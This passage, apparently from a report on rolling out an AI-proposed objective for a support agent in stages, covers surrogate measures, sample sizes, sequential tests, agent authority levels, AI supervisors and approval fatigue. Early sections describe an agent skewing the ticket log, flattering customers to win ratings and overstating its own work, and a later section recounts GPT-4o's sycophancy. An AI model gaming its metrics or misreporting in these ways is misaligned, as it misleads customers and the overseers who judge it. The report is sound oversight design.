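The support agent can't edit the ticket log, but much of the log depends on its decisions about whether a ticket is closed and whether a new message concerns an old problem. Suppose it labels 30% of repeat contacts as new problems. If the true rate of repeat contacts is 12%, the firm will see 8.4%. The adoption record calls for a pause when repeat contacts exceed 12% for two weeks, but the true rate would have to exceed about 17% to trigger that pause.

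The agent could do any of this without intending to. It could describe its own work with unfounded confidence, as the Replit agent did when it wrongly ruled out a rollback. A manager who reads only the agent's monthly summary can't tell whether that confidence is justified. Someone other than the agent should produce the figures used to decide whether to continue the objective, and should be able to trace each figure to individual customers.

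The agent can also influence customers directly, so even an accurate record may mislead. It could ask for a rating just after it solves an easy problem, or tell a customer that another message will delay the reply. Staff should choose whom to survey and when, without telling the agent.

### Measures for the support firm

The support firm needs at least one measure closely related to why customers leave, and it should never include that measure in the agent's score or instructions. The best candidate is whether the customer's problem is really solved. Two staff members could phone a random sample of customers 14 days after the agent closes their tickets. They would spend 50 hours a month on 300 ten-minute calls. At $40 an hour, that costs $24,000 a year, or 2% of the saving.

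| Measure | When it is available | Who collects it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems still unsolved after 14 days | Within a month | Support staff, by phone | Some customers won't answer |
| Repeat contacts through any channel | Within a month | Support staff, who label a sample themselves | Discouraged customers don't write again |
| Customers who switch off automatic renewal | Every month | Billing team | Many customers never change the setting |
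| Satisfaction among all customers | Every month | An outside survey company | The agent used to optimise it |
| Stolen-account reports that the agent closed by mistake | Within days | Head of security | Too rare for a small trial to rule out |
| Cancellations compared with the holdback group | Gradually, with the first full-year results in January 2028 | Billing team | Late |

The satisfaction survey should go to all customers, including those who haven't contacted support recently. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments tend to over-represent active users, and a customer who has given up on support may be the most likely to leave. The agent has so far tried to earn high ratings, so if satisfaction falls, some of the fall may only mean that the agent has stopped flattering people.

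Before the trial begins, the firm can estimate how much unsolved problems affect cancellations. Staff could read 1,000 tickets from customers who have since had a renewal date, mark which problems the agent left unsolved, and compare cancellation rates between customers with solved and unsolved problems. At 15 minutes a ticket, this would take 250 hours and cost $10,000. The estimate will be rough, because a customer whose business is failing may have more problems and also be more likely to cancel for other reasons. It is still good enough to show which measures deserve most attention.

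As renewals come in, the firm will have both a prediction and some real cancellations, and the two may disagree. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, offers a way to combine them, which Netflix has used:

Z = aP + (1 − a)Y

P is the estimated effect on the early measure, Y is the estimated effect on the real outcome, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight on the early measure should be higher if it has tracked the real outcome in past experiments, and should shrink towards zero as the experiment gets larger. Chou estimates this weight from past tests. The support firm has no past tests, so it would have to choose its weights by judgement and write them down before the trial.

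Suppose the surrogates predict 1.6 points of extra cancellations and the early renewals show 0.4 points. With a weight of 0.75 on the surrogates, the combined estimate is 1.3 points, just above the break-even point of 1.2. With equal weights, it is 1.0, and the firm would continue with the objective. The firm should give early renewals little weight at first because there are few of them and those customers have spent only a few months under the new objective.

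Only a long comparison can show whether the surrogates were any good. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments are very valuable for this purpose. The support firm should keep its holdback group until at least January 2028, even if the early results are good and it expands the new objective to everyone else. Each 1% of customers held back costs the firm $12,000 a year in lost savings. The results will also help the firm judge the agent's next proposal by giving it at least one past test for comparison.

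## Setting the size and length of each stage

The support firm will start with 5% of its customers and knows what it will measure. It still has to decide how long those 10,000 customers spend on the new objective before others join them, how many join next, and who stays on the old objective throughout. Technology companies often release changes in stages and usually have results within days. Apple, for example, lets developers release an app update to users over seven days on a fixed schedule (Li, Mao and Bojinov, *Balancing Risk and Reward*, 2023). The support firm's customers renew once a year, so its stages have to be much longer.

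### How LinkedIn expands a change

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes an early formal method for choosing stages, developed at LinkedIn to balance speed, quality and risk. The company was running more than 5,000 experiments a year, and in 2015 its staff used over 300 different sequences of stages. They spent about six days on a stage whether it covered 5% of users or 50%.

Xu and colleagues argue that small and large stages do different jobs. A small stage limits the damage if something is badly wrong, but it measures poorly. The variance of a comparison is proportional to

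1 / [q(1 − q)]

where q is the share of users who get the change. This is lowest at 50% and more than five times as high at 5%. LinkedIn therefore tells its teams to leave the small stages as soon as the risk looks tolerable, then spend at least a week at 50%.

A long stage with few users can even do more damage than a short one with many. Suppose a change cuts revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks loses as much revenue as giving it to everyone for 1.4 days, and the company still can't detect the drop. Testing it on 50% of users for two days loses as much as giving it to everyone for one day, and provides enough data to detect the drop.

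To decide whether a larger stage is safe, the method calculates

R(q) = |δ| × r × q

Here δ is the relative change in a measure and r is the share of users the change affects. The formula replaces very small values of r and q with a fixed minimum, so a disastrous change counts as risky even if it reaches few people. For the support firm, a rise in cancellations from 10% to 12% is a relative change of 20%, and the objective affects every customer. With 5% of customers in the stage, the risk is 0.2 × 1 × 0.05, or 1%, which means the firm's total cancellations rise by 1%. If the firm could tolerate 2%, it could start with 10% of customers.

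LinkedIn's software tests the evidence each day and recommends that staff expand, stop or wait. The company accepts up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that exceeds its limit, but only a 1% chance of stopping one that doesn't, because it can find bad experiments quickly. If the test is still undecided after seven days, the default is to expand. When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments under these rules, 71% reached the 50% stage, in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken.

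That default would be dangerous for the support firm. After seven days, only about 190 of its 10,000 trial customers have had a renewal date, and none has spent more than a week under the new objective. The test would almost certainly be inconclusive, and half of the firm's customers could be on the new objective before the end of January. The firm should instead make staying at 5% the default until it has the evidence.

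Industry tests are still short by this standard. Sigerson and colleagues report that they typically last three days to three months, and that retention is hard to measure in such tests when customers renew at fixed intervals. At least some newer systems allow more time. *AgentX* (2026) describes an AI agent that judges live tests of recommendation systems and can keep a change, discard it or extend the test.

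### How many renewals the firm needs

To detect a rise in cancellations from p₁ to p₂, the number of renewals the firm needs in each of two equal groups is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. For a rise from 10% to 12%, n is about 3,830. A 5% stage, with 10,000 customers, yields 833 renewals a month, so it needs about 4.6 months, while a 10% stage needs 2.3 months.

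Smaller effects take much longer to detect. For a rise of 1.2 percentage points, the firm's break-even point, it would need about 10,300 renewals per group, which would take just over a year at 5%. A 4.6-month stage can catch a badly harmful objective, but it can't reliably identify one that is only slightly worse than break-even. It has a one in five chance of missing even the two-point rise.

The firm could save time by comparing its 10,000 trial customers with all 190,000 others, since the billing system already records every renewal. It would then need only about 2,160 renewals from the trial customers, which would take 2.6 months. But those customers would have spent even less time under the new objective, and the length of that time may matter more than the number of customers.

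### Why the earliest renewals mislead

The calculation so far assumes that cancellations rise by two points as soon as the objective starts. If the effect instead builds evenly over a year, a customer due to renew after one month is only 0.17 points more likely to cancel. Among all customers due to renew in the first 4.6 months, the average rise is 0.38 points, and the firm's chance of detecting it falls from 80% to about 9%.

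| Share of customers in the stage | Time to detect the harm if it starts at once | Time to detect it if it builds over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 months | About 14 months |
| 10% | 2.3 months | About 11 months |
| 50% | Two weeks | About 6 months |

The table assumes a comparison group of equal size and the same 80% chance of detection. With ten times as many customers, the first wait is 90% shorter, but the second is only a little more than 50% shorter. A larger stage can't make up for customers having barely used the new service.

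Medical researchers face the same problem with drugs that take time to work. *Properties of the weighted log-rank test in the design of confirmatory studies* (2018) advises against an early check for lack of effect in such trials, because the check could easily stop the trial of a drug that works. The support firm could make a similar mistake if it expanded because the early renewals showed no harm.

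Nobody at the firm knows how fast the effect would build. Sigerson and colleagues' experts said that when social media platforms change how they rank posts, the effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap halves every month, the effect reaches about 94% of its final size after four months. Support customers may well take longer, because a yearly contract gives them less reason to act quickly.

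To set the minimum length of a stage, the firm can add up the time each measure needs for the effect to develop, for enough outcomes to be collected, and for someone to report them. The phone calls to customers, for example, give a first figure for unsolved problems in about six weeks. The stage has to last at least as long as the slowest measure the decision depends on.

### Counting harm that hasn't appeared

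If the objective raises the cancellation rate by two percentage points from the start, 200 more of the 10,000 trial customers will eventually cancel. After 4.6 months, 77 of those cancellations will have appeared in the billing data, with 123 still to come.

The firm could easily miss even the visible part by dividing by the wrong number. At a rate of 12%, about 460 of the 3,830 customers who have had a renewal date will have cancelled. If the firm divides those 460 by all 10,000 customers in the trial, it gets 4.6%, which looks far better than the usual 10%. Customers who haven't reached their renewal date haven't renewed yet, so the firm has to leave them out of the cancellation rate.

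But it shouldn't altogether ignore people whose outcome is still pending. *Group sequential methods for interim monitoring of randomized clinical trials* (2022) proposes using the information available about them, and reports that this gives stronger evidence for stopping early than the usual analysis. For example, a support customer due to renew in November may have already switched off automatic renewal in March.

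A firm that expands in stages can also set a limit on the total harm. In the method that Li, Mao and Bojinov propose, staff choose a budget for the harm across all stages and the greatest acceptable chance of exceeding it. With T stages and an overall chance of d, each stage can have a chance of

1 − (1 − d)^(1/T)

With three stages and an overall chance of 5%, the chance per stage is 1.7%. After each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget is left and makes the next stage as large as the remainder allows.

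The method uses each stage's outcomes to set the size of the next, which doesn't fit yearly renewals. Suppose the support firm's budget is 500 extra cancellations. After 4.6 months it can see 77, so the algorithm would calculate that 423 are left, when the real figure is about 300. Only 38% of renewals have arrived by then, so the firm should divide 77 by 0.38, which gives about 200, before subtracting from the budget. If the effect is still building, even 200 will be too low.

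### When no severe event has happened

Suppose none of the 10,000 trial customers has suffered a severe event, such as the theft of their private files. If each customer has a chance p of suffering one, the chance that none of n customers does is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 customers, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.03%. That still allows for up to 60 cases if the objective applies to all 200,000 customers.

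The rule only works with outcomes that are already known. If customers take months to discover a theft and only a quarter of the outcomes are known, the firm has outcomes for 2,500 people. The upper limit is then 0.12%, or 240 cases across the firm.

Some harms are too rare to rule out at any stage. To show that mistakes with stolen accounts harm fewer than one customer in 100,000 a year, the firm would need 300,000 customer-years without a case, which would take 18 months with every customer on the new objective. It therefore has to rely on sending reports of stolen accounts straight to a person.

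### Looking before all the results are in

During a stage of several months, the firm will want to check the results, but each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. If the objective is harmless and the firm tests once at the 5% significance level, that chance is 5%. If it tests every month for five months and acts on the first significant result, the chance is about 14%. With 20 tests, it is about 25%.

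Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The table compares an ordinary test with O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 scheme, which is very strict at first and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The table assumes 833 renewals a month in each group.

| Month | Gap in cancellations that triggers an ordinary test | Gap that triggers the stricter scheme |
|---|---|---|
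| 1 | 2.9 points | 6.7 points |
| 2 | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 4 | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

The stricter scheme loses very little by the fifth month. It would react slowly to a disaster in the first month, but the firm's limits on repeat contacts and stolen-account mistakes should catch that sooner than renewals would.

Delayed results cause another difficulty because they keep arriving after the firm has stopped a test. Hampson and Jennison (2013), in *Group sequential tests for delayed responses*, give the example of a cholesterol trial whose outcome takes four weeks to measure. The trial stops because its test statistic, 2.4, is above the limit of 2.3. The statistic then falls to 2.1 when results arrive from patients already under treatment, and nobody has decided in advance whether the trial still counts as a success.

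Their solution is to decide in two steps. If the statistic crosses an upper or lower limit at an interim look, the researchers stop enrolling patients but wait for every pending result before announcing a conclusion. They then compare the final statistic with a separate limit that they set before the trial. This limit is somewhat lower than the upper limit for stopping, so a small fall in the statistic doesn't overturn the result.

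Late results seldom change a trial's conclusion, but they are a useful check when the result was close. Hampson and Jennison consider a two-stage design in which the delay is 30% of the enrolment period, and a trial that stops exactly at the upper limit. If the treatment works as well as the researchers assumed, the final test declares it a success 96% of the time. If it has no effect, the final test wrongly declares it a success 46% of the time, so the late results prevent more than half of these errors.

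Once a limit is crossed, the support firm can likewise stop moving more customers to the new objective and set a date for its decision. Whether the customers already moved should stay on the new objective until then depends on how serious the suspected harm is.

Long delays reduce the benefit of interim looks. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) describes a trial that enrols eight patients a month and measures the outcome after a year. By the time the researchers have the 66 results they need for their first look, they have enrolled another 96 patients. Interim looks normally reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but in general, a delay longer than a quarter of the enrolment period removes at least half of that reduction.

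Mukherjee and colleagues also examined a schizophrenia trial that planned to enrol 220 patients in seven months and measure them after 24 weeks. Under the design that best fits its published size, the trial would have enrolled all 220 before the first interim look at the data. A trial with no interim looks would have needed only 214. They suggest fewer and later looks when the delay is long, although trials with interim looks still finish sooner on average.

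The more elaborate methods may not be worth the extra effort. *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses* (Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues, 2024) compared designs that plan for pending results with ordinary ones and found only limited gains overall. It concludes that researchers can choose between them mainly on practical grounds. For the support firm, that probably means checking the renewals once, when the stage ends, and using other measures to catch emergencies before then.

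### When groups affect each other

All these calculations assume that the new objective affects only the customers in the trial. If it also affects other customers, the trial could overstate or understate the harm. If the agent passes fewer of the trial customers' tickets to humans, support staff have more time for everyone else. Service in the comparison group improves, and the new objective looks more harmful than it is. If the agent rewrites the help pages and all customers read them, any harm from the new pages reaches both groups, so comparing them won't reveal it.

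The firm can prevent some of this by reserving a fixed number of staff hours for each group and showing the new pages only to trial customers. Separating what the agent learns is harder, because an agent that improves from everyone's tickets may carry behavior learned under one objective over to the other. But Sigerson and colleagues note that keeping an algorithm's data separate can make the test differ from what happens after launch, when the algorithm learns from everyone.

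Customers may also talk to one another. Suppose they buy the software through resellers with ten customers each, and those customers compare notes. The firm should then assign whole resellers to one objective or the other. This costs time, because customers of the same reseller tend to behave alike and each one adds less information. Statisticians multiply the required sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each cluster and ρ measures how alike its members are. If ρ is 0.05, the firm needs 45% more renewals, or about 5,550 per group, and the 5% stage takes 6.7 months.

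### When the objective changes during the test

Over several months, someone will probably want to improve the objective. Sigerson and colleagues report that in many long experiments, staff keep revising the change being tested, so the result reflects the whole series of versions and may not describe the last one. If the support firm alters the definition of "closed" in March and upgrades the agent's model in April, a result in June is an average of three different treatments.

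A company should freeze the objective, the definitions and the agent's version for the length of a stage. If it has to fix something dangerous, it should record the date and start the stage again from then, because customers have not been exposed to the revised version. Li, Mao and Bojinov suggest holding back part of the harm budget when staff expect to change what they are testing.

Conditions outside the test change too. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers have given little formal attention to staged releases of models whose incoming data are shifting. The paper argues that the length of the comparison and the margin for a rollback should be tested rather than set by habit.

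LinkedIn runs its main stage for a full week so that it covers weekdays and weekends. The equivalent cycle for the support firm is a year. A stage from January to June misses the end of the year, when customers close their accounts and billing advice matters most. Comparing random groups doesn't solve this, because neither group has been through December.

### Expanding the agent's authority

The firm can also limit what the agent may do at each stage. It might apply the new objective to 5% of customers and let the agent send password help without review, but have a person check every billing reply.

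*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out rules for increasing an AI agent's authority in stages. Weber and Taneja work at Pheo, a company that builds such systems. The agent holds a separate level of authority for each skill. It starts by only observing, then writes drafts that a person reviews in isolation, then writes drafts that a person approves before they take effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. For most promotions, the share of its outputs that people correct must be below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the system has an approved way to score quality, enough outputs must also pass that test. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic when the correction rate gets too high or the agent is given work too different from what it knows.

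The asymmetry makes sense, because a late promotion usually takes some extra staff time while a late demotion can harm customers. The requirement for improvement is odder, because an agent that has needed corrections in a steady 1% of cases from the beginning would never qualify, even if 1% is a good rate. The support firm could instead require a low correction rate for several periods in a row.

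Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean reviewers have stopped paying attention, and they recommend planting occasional errors to check. Suppose reviewers correct 60 of the agent's 2,000 billing drafts in a month. The head of billing adds 50 deliberately wrong drafts, which the system won't send even if someone approves them, and reviewers catch 30. If real errors are about as easy to spot as the planted ones, reviewers catch about 60% of them, so the agent made about 100 real errors and about 40 reached customers.

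Even attentive reviewers will record a low error rate if the mistakes come to light only months later, as some wrong billing advice does. The firm should check a sample of the agent's billing replies against customers' finished accounts before letting the agent send such replies on its own.

The demotion limit must allow for chance variation. If reviewers normally correct 3% of drafts, they will correct about 15 in a batch of 500, with a standard deviation of about 4. A limit of 25 would seldom be reached by chance. Once the agent sends replies on its own, someone must still review a random sample, or the firm will have no correction rate to act on.

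Weber and Taneja offer little evidence for this. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a language model scored the answers. The pilot tested ways to improve those answers, so it can't show whether the promotion and demotion rules prevent harm.

Success on short tasks is also weak evidence that an agent can manage a long plan. An agent that completes each of four independent steps 80% of the time will complete all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). It may do worse if it has to build on its own mistakes. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) cites a benchmark of linked software bugs in which agents fixed 58.9% when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to work from their own earlier changes. In another benchmark, scores were about 80% or higher on separate milestones, while the best score for continuous work was 38%.

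These are programming tasks, and some of the gap in the second benchmark may come from ordinary errors adding up. Still, the firm shouldn't let the support agent rewrite the help pages over several months without review just because it has a good record on single tickets. The firm should allow this only after the agent has completed a shorter series of linked changes and someone has checked the final result.

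It should also avoid expanding authority and customer numbers at the same time. If cancellations rise after both, nobody will know which to reverse.

### A schedule for the support firm

Suppose the 5% stage ends in June with no clear sign of harm. The operations director could expand to 25% of customers and stay there until the first full-year results in January 2028, or he could go straight to nearly everyone. If the objective is harmless, staying at 25% for those seven months would save about $525,000 less than full adoption.

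If the harm builds to two points over a year and lasts after withdrawal, seven months of full adoption lose about $467,000 after savings, and the smaller stage loses $117,000. The smaller stage is therefore better only if he puts the chance of harm above 60%, but then any expansion loses money on average, so he should stay at 5%. The result is the same for any share in between, because savings and harm both grow with the number of customers.

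A middle stage is still worthwhile if the firm couldn't afford the full loss, or if the stage tests something new. A month at 25% would cost about $75,000 in savings and show whether service stays good enough with five fewer support staff. LinkedIn similarly uses its later stages to check that its servers can handle the load.

The holdback group has to be large enough to detect the break-even gap of 1.2 points. If the firm holds back 1% of customers, it has 2,000 renewals a year from them and can reliably detect only a gap of about 1.9 points or more, even when it compares them with all its other customers. A 2.5% group could detect the break-even gap. But the firm should keep holding back all 10,000 customers from the trial's comparison group, which costs $60,000 a year in lost savings, because it also needs them as a comparison while it follows the first trial customers.

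| Period | Share on the new objective | What the firm can learn | Authority over billing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | None | Obvious errors, from drafts on copies of real tickets | Writes drafts that nobody sends |
| 4 January to early June 2027 | 5%, with another 5% as the comparison group | Changes in unsolved problems and any sudden rise in cancellations | Writes drafts for approval |
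| June 2027 | 25% | Whether service holds up with five fewer staff | No change |
| From July 2027 | 95%, with 5% held back | Slow effects, first among the original 10,000 | No change before January 2028 |

The original 10,000 customers stay six months ahead of most of the others, so their renewals give the firm some warning. By January 2028, all 10,000 will have come up for renewal, and the firm will have about a two in three chance of having detected a harm that builds to two points over a year.

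The schedule also helps with the support staff. Most of them would move in July 2027 instead of January, so the firm should ask the other department to start its six months then. The firm could then easily return to the old objective until January 2028.

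## Deciding at a checkpoint

In the invented firm's schedule, the 5% stage ends in early June 2027. The operations director then has to expand the objective, hold it at 5%, change it or withdraw it. Before the trial, the firm should write down who will decide, which results that person needs, and what happens if some of them are missing. The plan for missing results is easy to forget, but the firm needs one because an agent keeps pursuing its current objective until someone changes it, so the trial will continue if nobody decides in June.

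Missing evidence and inconclusive evidence call for different responses. If nobody phoned the customers, the firm knows little more than it did in January, and someone didn't do their job. If staff made every call but the results fit both a harmless objective and a harmful one, the firm has learned something, and more calls may settle the question.

A checkpoint can also go wrong when the evidence has arrived and some of it points to the problem.

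### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o in one update, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from being sycophantic (too eager to please). The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

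Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the staff's unease against the good results and decided to launch.

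The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

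The launch decision was the checkpoint most likely to catch the problem, because some testers had already noticed it. The favourable evidence was also weaker than it looked. OpenAI's small user tests track measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn those ratings. The model could therefore have scored well even if its answers helped no one.

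It is harder to say what rule OpenAI should have followed. The company doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out well. If they often do, a rule to stop at any sign of unease would block too many good updates. A more practical rule would be to hold the launch until someone has identified what might be wrong and tested for it. Here, staff could have checked whether the new model agreed with mistaken users more often than the old one did.

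A slower rollout might also have helped, but only if staff had looked at the model's responses during it. If OpenAI had paused at 10% of users for three days, most people might never have used the sycophantic version. But the small user test was already a stage of this kind, and it didn't reveal the problem because its measures didn't cover sycophancy.

On 2 May, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user ratings are good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It had also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using people's feedback. OpenAI announced these plans within days of the rollback, so its account can't show how well they worked.

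People at OpenAI chose the new reward, so this is not a case of an AI-proposed objective. But the support firm could easily make the same mistake if it trusted its ticket figures over the staff who talk to customers. The two people who phone customers should each write down whether she would expand the objective, and why, before seeing any totals. If either would not expand it, the director should answer her reason in writing before he does so.

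### Judging an action before it happens

Between checkpoints, the firm relies on reviewers to stop individual mistakes. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well AI models can do this job. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where an AI agent handled tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervising model either let the agent go ahead or substituted a different action. The supervisor could intervene only once per task, and it didn't know whether the task would otherwise fail.

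The test used recordings of 62 jobs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded. To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to the moment before it, made the supervisor's change, and let the agent finish the job five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action and compared the success rates.

| AI supervisor | Interventions in failing jobs | Rise in success rate of failing jobs | Interventions in succeeding jobs |
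|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing job, but more than half of those jobs still failed. Unneeded interventions did no measurable harm on average. In most of them, the supervisor issued its own refund or sent its own email in place of the agent's, and the agent still completed the job.

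False alarms would be a bigger problem at a firm whose agent seldom fails. In the test, 71% of the jobs were heading for failure. Suppose only 5% of the support agent's jobs are heading for failure, and a supervisor catches all of them but also intervenes in 12% of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, it would intervene in 50 that were failing and 114 that were not, so about 70% of its interventions would be unnecessary. If each intervention sent the ticket to a person, much of the expected saving could disappear.

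A firm also shouldn't choose a supervisor just because it explains past failures well. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could read a whole failed job before choosing which action to replace, 14.5 points more than when it supervised live jobs. During live jobs, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. The gap was not statistically significant for any of the three other models tested both ways.

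Canale and Soulis used one simulated shop, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failing jobs. Every job had a correct result that a program could check immediately, so the test can't show whether a supervisor would stop replies that are accurate but curt.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time seldom refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention after many such requests.

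The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive. If 3% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly 97%. Someone who rejected 3% at random would have the same approval rate but would approve nearly all the dangerous requests.

The two can be distinguished with planted errors, like those in the firm's billing drafts. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and showed each one a single clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

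An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Human approval added very little, because testers rejected only six of the 116 commands the check let through. But Anthropic was arguing for making this check the default in its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are at least making choices when they review plans. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, or they may disagree with them more often.

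A checkpoint on an objective is more like approving a plan, but it can also become a habit. If the support firm asked its director every month whether to continue, and he said yes ten times in a row, he would probably give the eleventh report less attention. The firm should hold only a few checkpoints. At each one, the director should write down his estimate of the harm and choose among the four options, so he can't just click "approve".

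### Provisional approval of cancer drugs

Drug regulators have much longer experience of adopting something on early evidence and checking it later. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company normally has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or better.

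In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed up 46 cancer drugs to which the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's report *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). The share is 51% if the seven drugs with trials still under way are excluded.

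The FDA had nevertheless given regular approval to 29 of the drugs (63%). Only 20 had shown a benefit, so at least nine received it without showing one. Among the accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023 that the agency made regular, it relied on evidence of longer survival in only 40% of cases. In most of the others, it relied on another early measure, such as the time before the cancer grew.

Cliff warned that after regular approval, the FDA finds it harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw a drug. The support firm would create a similar problem if it ended its holdback group early because a second surrogate looked good.

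Early approval also helped many patients. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines 90 accelerated approvals and about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. It estimates that early access added 76,164 years of life, with three of the approvals accounting for 68% of that gain. More than half of the patients received drugs that had not been shown to extend survival, and 17% received drugs for uses that later lost their approval.

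### Twelve years from approval to withdrawal

In 2011, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. In the trial behind the approval, 36.3% of women given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, versus 54.9% of those given a placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate*. The researchers had stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear. Trials stopped for this reason tend to exaggerate a drug's effect, because they often stop when chance has made the drug look unusually good.

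FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* reports that the confirmatory trial, nearly four times larger than the first, found no improvement in the babies' health. It also found no reduction in premature births, the early measure. Differences between the women in the two trials did not explain the change in results.

FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, according to the FDA. The agency withdrew the drug in April 2023, 12 years after approving it. Craven (2023) notes in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* that this was two and a half years after the agency first proposed to do so. Some doctors and pharmacies still had supplies when the drug was withdrawn.

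Congress changed the rules in December 2022, partly because companies were slow to start their trials. Some had not settled on a trial design or enrolled any patients more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. The FDA may now require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval, under the amended law in the U.S. Code, *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. The agency must also set conditions for any trial it requires by the approval date, and these can include a target date for finishing the trial. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, according to FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024).

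The law also sets out a faster withdrawal procedure, which the FDA can use if the trial fails to confirm the benefit or the company doesn't run it with proper diligence. The company can appeal in writing to the head of the agency or to someone who took no part in proposing the withdrawal. The support firm could use a similar rule, so that staff who disagree with the director's decision can ask the finance director to review it.

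The agency first used this procedure for Pepaxto, a blood-cancer drug it approved in February 2021 and withdrew three years later (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024, *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*). An FDA council judged the procedure better than the old one, but the council was judging its own agency's work, and one case can't show how much time the law saved.

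A regulator can also withdraw part of an approval. On 30 September 2026, the FDA withdrew approval of the lung-cancer drug Zepzelca for patients whose cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a trial had failed to show longer survival. The agency left another use of the drug in place (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The support firm could likewise remove the new objective for billing questions and keep it for forgotten passwords.

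### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The support firm can't use the 43% figure to estimate how likely its own objective is to succeed, because cancer drugs and support objectives have almost nothing in common. Delay is also more serious for cancer patients, who may have no other good treatment and can die during a long wait. The firm's customers already have a working support service, and delay mostly costs money.

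Unlike a drug, the support agent can also adapt to how people measure it. Early success is therefore probably weaker evidence for an AI-proposed objective than for a drug, even if their surrogates are equally good.

The firm can run the confirmatory trial itself, an advantage over the FDA, which usually depends on a company that is already selling the drug. The firm controls who gets the new objective and can keep a holdback group for a year. But the FDA is separate from the company, whereas the firm's director adopts the objective, receives the savings and judges the results himself. He therefore needs someone outside the project who can overrule him.

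### Reviews set by date and by condition

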